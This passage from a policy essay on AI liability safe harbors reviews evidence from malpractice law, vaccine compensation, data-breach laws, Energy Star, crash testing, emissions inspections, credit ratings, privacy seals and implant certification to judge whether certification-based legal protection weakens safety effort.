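The worry that required tests will become a ceiling rests on the assumption that people treat a legal standard as a target. Malpractice law is one place to test that assumption. Under the old locality rule, American doctors only had to follow the practices of other local doctors, and a patient who sued had to find a local doctor to testify. Many states later held doctors to a national standard.

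Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, measured how often doctors used various treatments and diagnostic procedures in each state. After a state adopted the national standard, the gap between its rates and the national rates narrowed by 30 to 50 percent. County surgery rates also moved toward the national rate, and more strongly in rural counties, as Frakes et al. (2015) reported in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*

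The new rule changed what the law demanded, but doctors remained liable. Their response suggests that the content of a standard affects what people do. But a gap can narrow because low-rate states catch up, high-rate states cut back, or both. Only cutting back would resemble a ceiling, and the 30 to 50 percent figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

A conference paper on the same legal change, *The Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access to Physician Services*, does separate regions that started below the national average from those that started above it, though for a different outcome. In regions where surgical specialists made up a smaller share of doctors than they did nationally, the share rose after the switch. In regions that started above the national average, it did not fall. But the result concerns which doctors work where. A specialist with an established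 city practice is unlikely to leave because the legal standard has changed, whereas a doctor can stop ordering a test much more easily.

Even clear evidence that doctors cut back on surgery would be hard to interpret, because some of the operations may have been unnecessary. Evidence of cutbacks in AI testing would also be hard to interpret if developers had run some tests mainly to have something to show a jury.

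Caps on damages and other changes in how much money patients can win seem to have had little effect on medical practice. Frakes and Jena suggest that this is because the law mostly requires doctors to do what doctors customarily do. A standard that copies current practice gives nobody a reason to improve on it, however large the damages. They found evidence that changing the clinical standard has more effect.

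By this account, what a safe harbor requires could matter more than how strongly it protects developers. A condition that developers write for themselves, as in Illinois's SB 3444, may be even less demanding than a standard based on custom, because a developer's protocol doesn't have to match what other developers do.

### Patients who could not sue

The US military's health system comes closer to a grant of immunity. Active-duty service members who received careless treatment at a military hospital could not sue over it. Family members treated there could, and so could anyone treated at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how doctors practice when they have no reason to fear a lawsuit.

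The study compared changes in spending on active-duty patients and their families when base hospitals closed, which pushed patients toward civilian hospitals. Active-duty patients gained the right to sue when they moved, while family members had it all along. If spending on active-duty patients rises by more than spending on their families, the difference is probably due to liability. A simple comparison of the two groups would mislead because they differ in age and health, and patients may also choose which hospital to use.

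Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the effect seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the work.

Doctors ran fewer tests when they could not be sued, which is the behavior that critics of AI safe harbors predict. But the abandoned tests seem to have done little for patients, and even complete and unconditional immunity reduced spending by only about 5 percent, presumably because doctors also have training, professional pride and colleagues who notice their mistakes.

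The effect on AI developers may well be larger. A developer pays for its own tests and may see a competitor release first, while a military doctor faces neither pressure when ordering another test. The consequences of skipping a test would also be harder to see. Researchers can look for harm in hospital records because the records cover many patients and harm often appears within months. If a developer drops a test for a danger that causes an accident once in twenty years, there will probably be no accident for years, whether or not the test mattered.

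### Vaccines with an FDA minimum

Vaccine makers gained legal protection while a regulator kept its own requirements in place. In the early 1980s, more and more families sued over neurological illnesses they attributed to the whooping cough component of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine (DTP). Between 1980 and 1986, people suing over vaccines sought a total of $3.6 billion. Congress feared that manufacturers would leave the market, so it created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which took effect in October 1988.

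Under the program, an injured person must first claim compensation from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. Someone who accepts an award gives up the right to sue the manufacturer. Someone who rejects it can still sue but can't use several common arguments, such as that the manufacturer failed to warn of the risk. The FDA continued to decide which vaccines companies could sell.

Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (2010) that if the FDA already requires more safety than lawsuits alone would produce, exempting products from liability lowers prices and leaves safety unchanged.

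#### Prices

One study estimated the cost of lawsuits by comparing DTP with a vaccine that lacked the whooping cough component and attracted few lawsuits. In 1975 the two cost almost the same, 76 and 74 cents a dose. By 1986 the difference was $14.58, and liability accounted for nearly 96 percent of the price of DTP. After the vaccine injury compensation program began, the inflation-adjusted price of DTP before tax fell 34 percent, from $11.78 in 1988 to $7.73 by 1995, while the price of the comparison vaccine rose slightly. Prices for measles, mumps and rubella vaccines fell by 22 to 31 percent from their 1988 highs.

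The price evidence is convincing, because vaccines with few lawsuits showed no such fall, and it supports Ball's point that liability can become extremely expensive for a useful product. But lower prices don't show whether the vaccines stayed as safe, since a manufacturer that saved money by taking less care could also charge less.

#### Safety

There is much less evidence about safety. Philipson and colleagues counted problems reported to a national database between 1990 and 2006. Five childhood vaccines introduced before the program averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses, compared with 9.3 for eight introduced afterwards. The difference could be due to chance, and they conclude that the program did not lead to more dangerous vaccines.

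The reports begin in 1990, more than a year after the protection took effect, so the older vaccines in the comparison had the same protection as the newer ones throughout the period. If protection had made every manufacturer slightly careless, both groups would have become less safe and the comparison would not have shown it. Philipson and colleagues reason that the older vaccines probably didn't become less safe, since their design didn't change, but they concede that manufacturing might have changed.

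The measure is also poor. Nobody checks whether the vaccine caused the reported problem, and the rates use the number of children of the recommended age, not the number vaccinated. The study describes DTaP, which replaced DTP in the 1990s, as the safer of the two, but its table lists 8.4 reports per 100,000 doses for DTaP and 4.4 for DTP. Because the measure makes the safer vaccine look nearly twice as dangerous, it can't rule out a modest decline in care.

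The study also cites a 1993 RAND report for the claim that drug companies seldom do more than the FDA requires, for example by running extra clinical trials. Philipson and colleagues take this as a sign that the FDA demands more than lawsuits would. A critic could call the same behavior a ceiling, and both readings could be right. Drug companies were still liable for failing to warn patients, so they were stopping at the requirement without any safe harbor. Where firms already do that, there is no extra testing for legal protection to discourage, and the outcome depends on how good the required tests are. The FDA's tests are demanding. New drugs go through three phases of human trials, the last of which typically involves more than 1,000 patients.

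#### What replaced the lawsuits

Vaccine victims still received compensation after manufacturers gained legal protection. Average payments rose from about $420,000 for claims in the early 1980s to about $1 million under the compensation program, in 2008 dollars, although the kinds of injury may have changed. Under the older system, firms had spent between $7 and $22 on legal and administrative expenses for each dollar of compensation. By 2009 the program had paid victims about $2.3 billion and spent roughly $140 million on lawyers, not counting its own administrative costs.

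The tax also preserved some incentive to be careful, at least at first. Until 1998 it reflected the expected liability costs of each vaccine, at $4.56 for DTP and 6 cents for the version without the whooping cough component. A manufacturer that developed a safer vaccine could hope for a lower tax and so a lower price for buyers. Since 1998 the tax has been 75 cents for each disease that a dose covers, whatever the risk. Philipson and colleagues don't test whether the change affected safety. Illinois's SB 3444 has no compensation fund of this kind, so victims of a critical harm would lose their claim without getting a substitute.

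### Encryption and lost patient data

State laws on lost data show what can happen when a safe harbor names one precaution. Most states require companies to notify customers after losing their personal data. Many of these laws contain a safe harbor for companies that had encrypted the data, or scrambled it so that only someone with a key or password can read it. The safe harbor spares a company the cost and embarrassment of notification but doesn't protect it from lawsuits. These laws can therefore show whether firms concentrate on a listed measure, but not whether immunity makes them careless.

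Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, followed 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008. About 1.9 percent of them had a publicized data loss in an average year. After controlling for size, finances and computer systems, Miller and Tucker found that the chance of a loss was 0.4 percentage points higher, or about a fifth higher, at hospitals that used encryption software. Those hospitals had more losses from mislaid equipment and fraud, but no detectable difference in losses from theft.

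Troy Beaumont Hospital in Michigan lost the records of 28,400 patients in 2006 when someone stole a laptop from a nurse's car. The hospital had encrypted the data, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. Miller and Tucker speculate, without direct evidence, that staff take less care of equipment when they think the data is safe, and that hospitals with encryption pay less attention to which employees can open the files.

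#### Did encryption cause the losses?

Another possible explanation is that hospitals with more valuable data buy encryption and also lose more data. To address this, Miller and Tucker used the state exceptions for encrypted data, which give hospitals an additional reason to adopt encryption that is unrelated to their own risk. When they modeled adoption this way, encryption was still associated with more losses. They also checked states that had such an exception but left hospitals out of the notification law, and found no additional adoption there.

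The method assumes that nothing else affecting data loss changed in those states when the exception took effect. Volunteers collected the reports from news stories and public records, so the study misses losses that nobody publicized. The hospital survey asked only whether a hospital used encryption, not how widely. Some of the lost files may have been unreadable and therefore harmless.

Many of the laws set a poor condition for exemption. Of the 41 that Miller and Tucker list (40 states and the District of Columbia), 26 exempted all encrypted data, even if the thief also had the key. A hospital could qualify under these laws by installing encryption software, even if it left the password in plain view. Another ten withdrew the exemption if someone had compromised the key, which ties it more closely to whether patients are safe. Miller and Tucker recommend that policy also cover staff training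 and control over who can open files.

An AI bill that named particular tests could have the same effect. Developers might run those tests and pay less attention to other risks, such as employees copying a model's files. A broad requirement, such as SB 3444's list of seven topics, makes this less likely, but it lets the developer decide how much to do about each topic.

#### Ohio's defense for a whole security program

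Ohio adopted a broader condition in 2018. Its Data Protection Act gives a company an affirmative defense against claims that its failure to take reasonable security measures caused a data breach. To qualify, the company must have created, maintained and followed a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. The program can reflect the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. When the institute revises its framework, the company has a year to update its program.

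Utah passed a similar law in 2021. A company loses the defense if it knew of a threat, failed to act on it in a reasonable time, and the threat then led to the breach. Connecticut's version, from the same year, protects companies only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. Iowa followed in 2023.

These laws closely resemble the March 2025 version of SB 813. Unlike that bill, Ohio's law doesn't rely on designated certifiers, so a company has to persuade a court that its program met the framework and that it followed the program. That makes the defense harder to claim than one based on a certificate, and a program that exists only on paper should not be enough. Utah's exception for known threats gives a company a reason not to look for them, as in the models of developers that prefer not to know.

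Miller and Tucker's data ends ten years before Ohio acted in 2018, so it can't show whether a whole program works better than a single listed measure. Testing that would require comparing companies' security practices in Ohio with those in similar states before and after 2018. Counts of publicized breaches would be a poor substitute, because a company with a better program is likely to detect more breaches.

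#### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism products after the September 11 attacks. A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews the technology. If the department designates it, the seller's liability for an act of terrorism can't exceed the insurance that the department requires it to carry, and victims can't win punitive damages. If the department also certifies the technology, the law presumes that the seller has a complete defense. A plaintiff can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct when it submitted information to the department.

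The act therefore resembles the strongest AI proposals, except that a government department examines the product and the seller must carry insurance. Its effect on safety effort is harder to observe than that of a medical rule, because the protection matters only after a terrorist attack, and attacks are too rare to compare injury rates usefully. A researcher would have to look at what sellers do between attacks, such as how often they test, update and repair approved products compared with similar unapproved ones. The studies of devices, doctors, vaccines and hospitals do not estimate this.

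### Why the results differ

Doctors at military hospitals ran fewer tests on patients who couldn't sue, and device makers seem to have worked harder on safety once they lost their defense against lawsuits. Vaccine makers gained protection with no visible effect on safety. The likeliest explanation, proposed by Philipson and colleagues, is that the effect of protection depends on how strict the remaining requirements are. A vaccine maker still had to satisfy the FDA, which probably required more than the company would have done out of fear of lawsuits. A Class II device maker usually had to show only that its product was equivalent to an older one. The Institute of Medicine judged in 2011 that this process was not enough to assure safety, so liability could still improve it.

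This explanation also fits the 2015 device change. Removing clearance didn't seem to matter, as we would expect if clearance was adding little and patients could still sue.

But protection may have reduced care without the vaccine study detecting it. The study compared 13 vaccines using unreliable reports, so it would detect only a large effect. The vaccine program is therefore weak evidence that legal protection is harmless, though it is good evidence that protection lowers prices.

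The military and device results also differ on whether the additional care prevented harm. Doctors ordered fewer tests without measurable harm to patients, whereas device makers that faced lawsuits seem to have prevented injuries. The kind of precaution may explain the difference. A doctor who fears a lawsuit can order one more scan for a patient who probably doesn't need it, and the scan helps nobody else. A manufacturer that redesigns a device protects everyone who uses it. AI testing could be either kind. Repeating a standard test so that a lawyer can cite it resembles the scan, while finding and fixing a dangerous ability before release resembles the redesign.

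The AI bills' requirements look more like device clearance than drug trials. SB 3444 would require less than clearance does, since no agency would review a developer's protocol before the model goes on sale. The March 2025 version of SB 813 could have been stricter or laxer, depending on the certifier. The vaccine program was relatively safe to try because an experienced regulator had already been setting demanding tests for decades, and neither bill has such a regulator.

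Frontier developers with billions of dollars in revenue resemble the large manufacturers in Rogers's study, which had the most to fear from losing their defense. A safe harbor would therefore weaken a legal threat that these developers have reason to take seriously.

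## How certified firms and their certifiers behave

Natural experiments like the medical device reclassifications are scarce because legislators seldom change the legal protection of one group of firms while leaving a similar group's unchanged. Records of everyday certification, such as which products went on sale, which cars passed inspection and which companies earned a good credit rating, are much easier to find. Most of these certificates provide something other than protection from lawsuits, but the federal safe harbor for children's online privacy combines private certifiers with legal protection.

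Nobody assigned firms to these schemes at random, so the firms that took part may have differed from the others to begin with. That difference could explain the whole result in some of the studies but explains very little in others.

### Stopping at the threshold

#### Refrigerators

Energy Star is a label that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets manufacturers put on energy-efficient products. The label doesn't protect them from lawsuits, but some customers will pay extra for it. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, estimated that it adds 1 to 6 percent to the price of a refrigerator.

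Federal law limits each refrigerator's electricity use according to its size and features. To earn the label, a model had to use at least 10 percent less than its limit before 2004, 15 percent less from January 2004, and 20 percent less from April 2008. A refrigerator with a limit of 600 kilowatt-hours a year therefore qualified at 510 or less in 2005 and at 480 or less in 2009, and one that used only 400 got the same label.

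Houde collected federal and state records of the full-size refrigerators on sale in the United States between 2003 and 2011. Most models fell into two clusters, one just meeting the legal limit on energy use and one just meeting the Energy Star requirement. Each time the EPA raised the Energy Star requirement, the second cluster moved with it. The EPA usually announced a change a year in advance, and manufacturers brought out models that met the new requirement within that year. Once it took effect, they dropped the models that had lost the label. Few models did much better than the label required unless the EPA had announced a stricter requirement.

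Differences between manufacturers don't explain this pattern, because each manufacturer tended to sell both certified and uncertified models. A general improvement in technology doesn't explain it either, because it would not produce a cluster at exactly 15 percent that later moved to exactly 20 percent.

The label seems to have made many products more efficient. The share of models that barely met the legal maximum for energy use tended to shrink over time. Models that met the 2004 requirement used an average of 538 kilowatt-hours a year, compared with 615 for models that never qualified, even though the certified models were slightly larger.

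But manufacturers had little reason to exceed the requirement. Some customers look only for the label and ignore the detailed energy information, so they pay no more for a refrigerator that beats the requirement by a wide margin. Houde argues in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* that a pass/fail certificate can therefore crowd out the best products. When the requirement changed in April 2008, 1,193 of the 2,752 models at one large retailer lost their certification, although the refrigerators themselves had not changed. Losing the label lowered what customers paid for them by about 1 to 3 percent relative to other models.

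Houde mentions another possible explanation, that manufacturers hold back better technology so that the EPA won't discover how strict it could be. Similarly, if a certifier raises its requirements whenever an AI developer shows that a harder test is feasible, developers have a reason not to show it.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Houde presents the clusters in graphs and doesn't estimate how many models of higher efficiency manufacturers would have sold without the label, so the size of any ceiling is unknown. The efficiency figures also come from the manufacturers. For most of the period, a company could certify a product by sending the EPA a list of models that qualified. The EPA began to require independent tests for some products in 2010, after government investigators found the program too lenient. In Gujarat, a similar cluster in the auditors' reports mostly disappeared when engineers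 repeated the measurements, and some of the refrigerator cluster may also come from inaccurate reporting. Reporting can't explain all of it, because certified models were built differently. For example, 28 percent of models that met the 2004 requirement used sensors to control cooling, compared with 11 percent of models that never qualified.

#### The side of the car that nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, crash-tests cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. A manufacturer can sell a car without a rating. A good rating brings publicity, including a place on the institute's list of recommended vehicles, but doesn't protect the manufacturer from lawsuits.

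In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a "small overlap" test, in which only the outer quarter of a car's front end, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

The institute then ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all of which had earned a good rating on the driver's side. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) is the technical account. The table gives the provisional ratings and whether the front structure looked the same on both sides when engineers took off the bumper covers.

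| Vehicle | Looked the same on both sides | Passenger-side rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Yes | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Yes | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | No | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Yes | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | No | Poor |

The barrier pushed 13 inches farther into the RAV4 on the passenger side than on the driver's side, and the passenger door came open. In the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off. The Forester and the CX-5 also held up much worse on the passenger side. The IIHS thinks their manufacturers probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side alone, a difference nobody could see from outside.

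Seven vehicles are a small sample, and some of the differences have innocent explanations. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side, so a car is never perfectly symmetrical. The gaps for the Tucson and the CR-V are small enough to be ordinary variation between tests.

But the CR-V and the RAV4 both did well when the engineers hit their passenger sides in an older test, in which the barrier covers 40 percent of the car's width. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that many models are sold worldwide and undergo that test in countries where the driver sits on the right, so manufacturers have a reason to strengthen both sides. The IIHS was the only organization running the small overlap test. Of the two kinds of crash, the RAV4 failed to protect the passenger only in the one that nobody tested on that side. This comparison involves only two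 vehicles, but the result is hard to explain by anything except the tests.

The manufacturers weren't necessarily being careless. Every car on the road has a driver, but many have no passenger, and the IIHS had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles sooner. There is also no sign that the test made passengers less safe than before.

The result does show that firms can stop at a test without any safe harbor. Injured passengers could sue Toyota or Nissan throughout, but that threat did not lead either company to give the passenger side the protection it had already engineered for the driver. Here, as with drug companies that seldom exceed the FDA's requirements, there would have been little extra effort for legal protection to discourage.

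Adding a test seems to work. The IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first round had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), although airbags and seat belts still needed improvement. Five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating in April 2018, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018), compared with one of seven two years earlier. The vehicles in these rounds were not all the same, so the comparison is rough.

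The institute's side-impact test followed a similar pattern over a longer period. When the test began in 2003, only about one model in five earned a good rating, and almost all do now. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* credits that improvement with saving lives. But when the institute made the test harder, 20 small SUVs with good ratings under the old version got widely different results. The old test had stopped distinguishing better cars from worse ones, even though some manufacturers had gone well beyond its requirements and others had not.

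The IIHS can choose a new test by studying how people die in cars. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. A certifier of AI models has no such record for the worst AI accidents, so it would have a harder time noticing which dangers its tests had left out.

### Lenient certifiers

#### Car inspections in New York

In New York State, private garages, dealers and gas stations check whether cars meet emissions rules. To keep driving a car that fails, its owner needs to repair it and have it pass a new test, or get a one-year waiver after spending $450 on repairs.

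Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied all 28 million computer-based vehicle inspections at New York State's 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price, but they can compete by passing cars. A customer whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to come back the following year. Most stations also do repairs, so they can lose that income too, and annual service on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee costs about $2,200.

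The study measures competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. One more rival raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. That increase is small, but only 7 percent of cars fail. Using a slightly smaller estimate, Bennett and colleagues calculated that each additional rival leads stations to pass about one more in every hundred cars that should fail. The first rival makes about three times as much difference as the average one, and the pass rate keeps rising until about the sixth.

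Several comparisons within the data make it unlikely that stations in crowded areas simply see better cars. The table shows the most useful ones.

| Type of car or station | Change in pass rate for each additional rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 onward | About 0 |
| Non-luxury cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | No reliable change |
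| Stations open for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |

The strongest evidence comes from comparing older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before the test, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car's computer has had time to check the engine. Cars built before 2001 may take the test with two of these indicators unset, and newer cars with only one. Cheating is therefore easier with older cars, and competition raised the pass rate only for those. If the cause were drivers in crowded areas looking after their cars better, newer cars should have passed more often too.

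Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch stations, so garages gain less by pleasing them. New stations need customers quickly and respond most strongly to rivals. But with no rivals, a new station's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established station's. By these figures, it would take four or five rivals before new stations became more lenient than established ones. The idea that unscrupulous new stations corrupt honest established ones therefore fits only the most crowded areas.

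The study also looked at 442 stations that inspect only their owners' vehicles, such as those of a city or a utility company. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points for each neighboring station, which competition can't explain. The reason may be that city driving is hard on fleet vehicles. If it is equally hard on private cars, the main estimate is too low.

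The study infers leniency from pass rates because nobody retested the cars, whereas the Gujarat experiment measured it. Still, the study covers nearly every relevant inspection over four years, and I know of no simpler explanation that fits all the comparisons.

New York also supervises its stations closely, yet competition raised pass rates. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, at least one at every station, and revoked 66 licenses.

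The size of the first rival's effect matters for AI because very few organizations could act as certifiers. A market with two certifiers would already face most of the competitive pressure that the New York stations felt. A single certifier would not face that pressure, but it would still have a monopolist's incentive to be lenient when its certificate grants immunity.

#### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a private firm's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower pays for it. A good rating lowers the interest the borrower has to offer, and many investors, such as pension funds, are allowed to hold only bonds rated "investment grade", meaning above a certain point on the scale.

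Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business. Then a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P reacted.

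Ratings from S&P and Moody's rose where Fitch gained more market share. When Fitch's share went up by 14 percentage points, a typical amount of variation in the data, about one company in five received a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A-minus. The figure was one in nine when Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and accounted for their finances, and one in 17 for individual bonds.

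Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn argue that certifier shopping doesn't explain this. Shopping works only if a company can escape a bad rating, and S&P and Moody's rate almost every corporate bond sold to the public in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn did find some evidence of shopping, because bonds that Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two agencies, perhaps because disappointed companies sought a third opinion. But that would make S&P's and Moody's ratings look lower where Fitch was strong, and they were higher.

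Their preferred explanation is reputation. An agency has a reason to be accurate because its good name will bring in fees for years. A new competitor reduces those future fees, which weakens its reason to be accurate. Customers are also slow to notice inaccurate ratings, because many bonds run for ten or twenty years.

If this is right, certifiers can become more lenient without any client leaving. Having the state assign AI auditors would stop developers from picking the most lenient one, but it would not give auditors a reputation worth protecting.

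Shopping for a favorable certifier could be a greater danger in AI than in corporate bonds. Rating agencies can rate a public company against its wishes because its accounts are published. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies can't do this for complicated bundles of loans, because the issuer can avoid a rating by withholding information. An AI developer is more like the issuer of such a bundle, because an auditor needs the developer's cooperation to examine its internal records or an unreleased model.

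Fitch might have grown in industries where ratings were about to rise for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's borrowing or profits. They also predicted Fitch's growth from its 1995 market shares, which later events could not have affected. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved features of each industry in a different way and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

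Studies of other markets don't settle the dispute. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers national governments' ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch's market share grew, but lower ones after growth by a fourth agency, DBRS, which itself seems to have been lenient. Agencies inflated ratings less when regulators put pressure on them. Becker and Milbourn also cite work on insurance companies, whose ratings became more informative when S&P began competing with the only existing agency, and on stock analysts, where competition also helped. Unlike an AI auditor whose client is the developer, stock analysts earn their income indirectly from investors who use their forecasts, and those forecasts soon prove right or wrong.

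The New York inspections are better evidence than the credit ratings that competition makes certifiers more lenient. The effect on inspections is small but holds up under several checks, while the effect on credit ratings is larger but disputed.

### Privacy seals and the children's safe harbor

#### Who asks for a seal

In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from private companies to reassure visitors that their personal information was safe. The best-known issuer was TRUSTe.

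Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The gap remained among complex commercial sites, which have more opportunities to misbehave and more reason to want a seal. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman describes comparing TRUSTe's list of certified sites with SiteAdvisor's results for more than 500,000 popular websites. SiteAdvisor's robots checked downloads for spyware and gave out fresh email addresses to see whether spam followed. The service rated 5.4 percent of the certified sites as untrustworthy.

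Edelman set out to show selection, so it doesn't undermine this result. He argues that TRUSTe granted seals without much checking, so the sites that applied were those with the most to gain from looking honest. The comparison doesn't suggest that a seal made any site worse. If checking matters, a stricter certifier should attract better clients, and an earlier version of the paper, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competitor whose seal did better.

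TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a monitoring tool with no authority on privacy. It conceded that its own program would err toward rating companies as trustworthy, but said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way. Some of the sites Edelman had named were no longer in the program, and one had appeared on its customer list because of a database error. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The two services also measured different things, since a site can send spam and still follow its published privacy policy. These objections might partly explain the high rate of bad sites among those with seals, but they don't easily explain why sites without seals did better on the same test.

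Adverse selection would be a particular danger for a voluntary AI safe harbor. The developers that most want protection are those that expect to be sued, and a certifier that checks little would give them that protection. A careful developer would gain less, because it already has a good defense under negligence law.

#### COPPA

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. An industry group can ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to approve a program with its own privacy guidelines. A company that joins the program and follows the guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's rule, and the program, rather than the FTC, usually handles any lapses.

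COPPA's safe harbor is the existing program most similar to the March 2025 version of SB 813, which also relied on state-approved private certifiers. But COPPA gives parents no right to sue, so its safe harbor protects companies from a regulator, while SB 813 would have protected them from lawsuits by victims.

In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018), Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues built a system that automatically runs Android apps and observes what they do with personal data. They tested 5,855 of the most popular free children's apps and found that a majority were potentially violating COPPA, mainly because of software components from other companies.

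*Why Some Children's Apps Might Not Be as Safe as You Think* (Nazerian, 2018) reports a comparison of 237 apps certified by the safe harbor programs with a larger sample of uncertified apps. The comparison found little difference between the two groups, and in some respects the certified apps may have been worse.

Which companies chose to certify could have skewed the results in either direction. Companies that collect a lot of data about children have the most reason to seek protection, so certification may have improved apps that started out below average. Alternatively, careful companies may have joined, and the certificate may have achieved nothing. The study looked at a single point in time, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. The violations it detected were also only potential ones, which a court might not confirm.

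Even so, a certificate that stands in for compliance should indicate compliance, and this one didn't. That is evidence of paper compliance under a real safe harbor. It is weaker evidence of a ceiling, because most of the uncertified apps also fell short of the law, and nobody measured whether companies did less after they joined.

The kind of check may explain part of the failure. An app maker can write a sound privacy policy and still include an advertising component that collects data the policy rules out. A certifier that reads the policy will miss this data collection, which a program that runs the app will catch. Illinois's SB 3444 has the same weakness because it relies on the developer's own documents.

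The FTC has since acted against the certifiers themselves. In 2014 it accused TRUSTe, which ran an approved children's program and a general seal business, of skipping many of the yearly re-checks it advertised, and TRUSTe settled. In 2021 the FTC removed another program, run by Aristotle International, from its approved list after raising concerns that the program wasn't monitoring its members well enough. Both cases came many years after the FTC first approved safe harbor programs, which suggests that the power to withdraw approval did little to keep certifiers alert in the meantime.

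The FTC tightened the rule in 2025, and programs must now publish lists of their members and give the FTC more information about how they operate. A public list makes it much easier for outsiders to test certified apps and compare them across programs. If one program's apps were consistently worse and companies kept moving into it, that would be direct evidence of certifier shopping under a safe harbor.

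## Cases where certificates and paperwork stood in for safety

Figures on car inspections and privacy seals suggest that some certifiers approve things they shouldn't, but they don't explain how a dangerous product keeps its certificate for years. Court judgments and congressional investigations sometimes do. Three well-documented failures involved breast implants, melons and payment cards. The implant maker needed its certificate to sell in Europe, the melon farm's audit reassured retailers, and the store chain's certificate let it accept credit cards, but none of the three protected its holder from lawsuits.

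### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. Under European law, it could sell them only with a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. To use the mark, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a private organization that an EU country has designated to check products. Manufacturers choose their own notified body, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. According to the Spanish news agency EFE, the mark gave PIP access to markets in more than 60 countries.

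TÜV's job was to check PIP's quality system, meaning its written procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. It approved the system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to examine the design. PIP submitted its design file on February 25, 2004, and TÜV issued the certificate on March 15.

The file described implants filled with a particular brand of medical silicone, but from October 2002 PIP filled many of them with an unapproved industrial gel. French health inspectors discovered this on a visit to the factory in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Because the implants might rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, France's health ministry advised women to have them removed. A French court later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

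According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never inspected business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

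Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that TÜV had a private contract with PIP and that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients. It also found TÜV not at fault, because announced visits were enough as long as nobody suspected anything.

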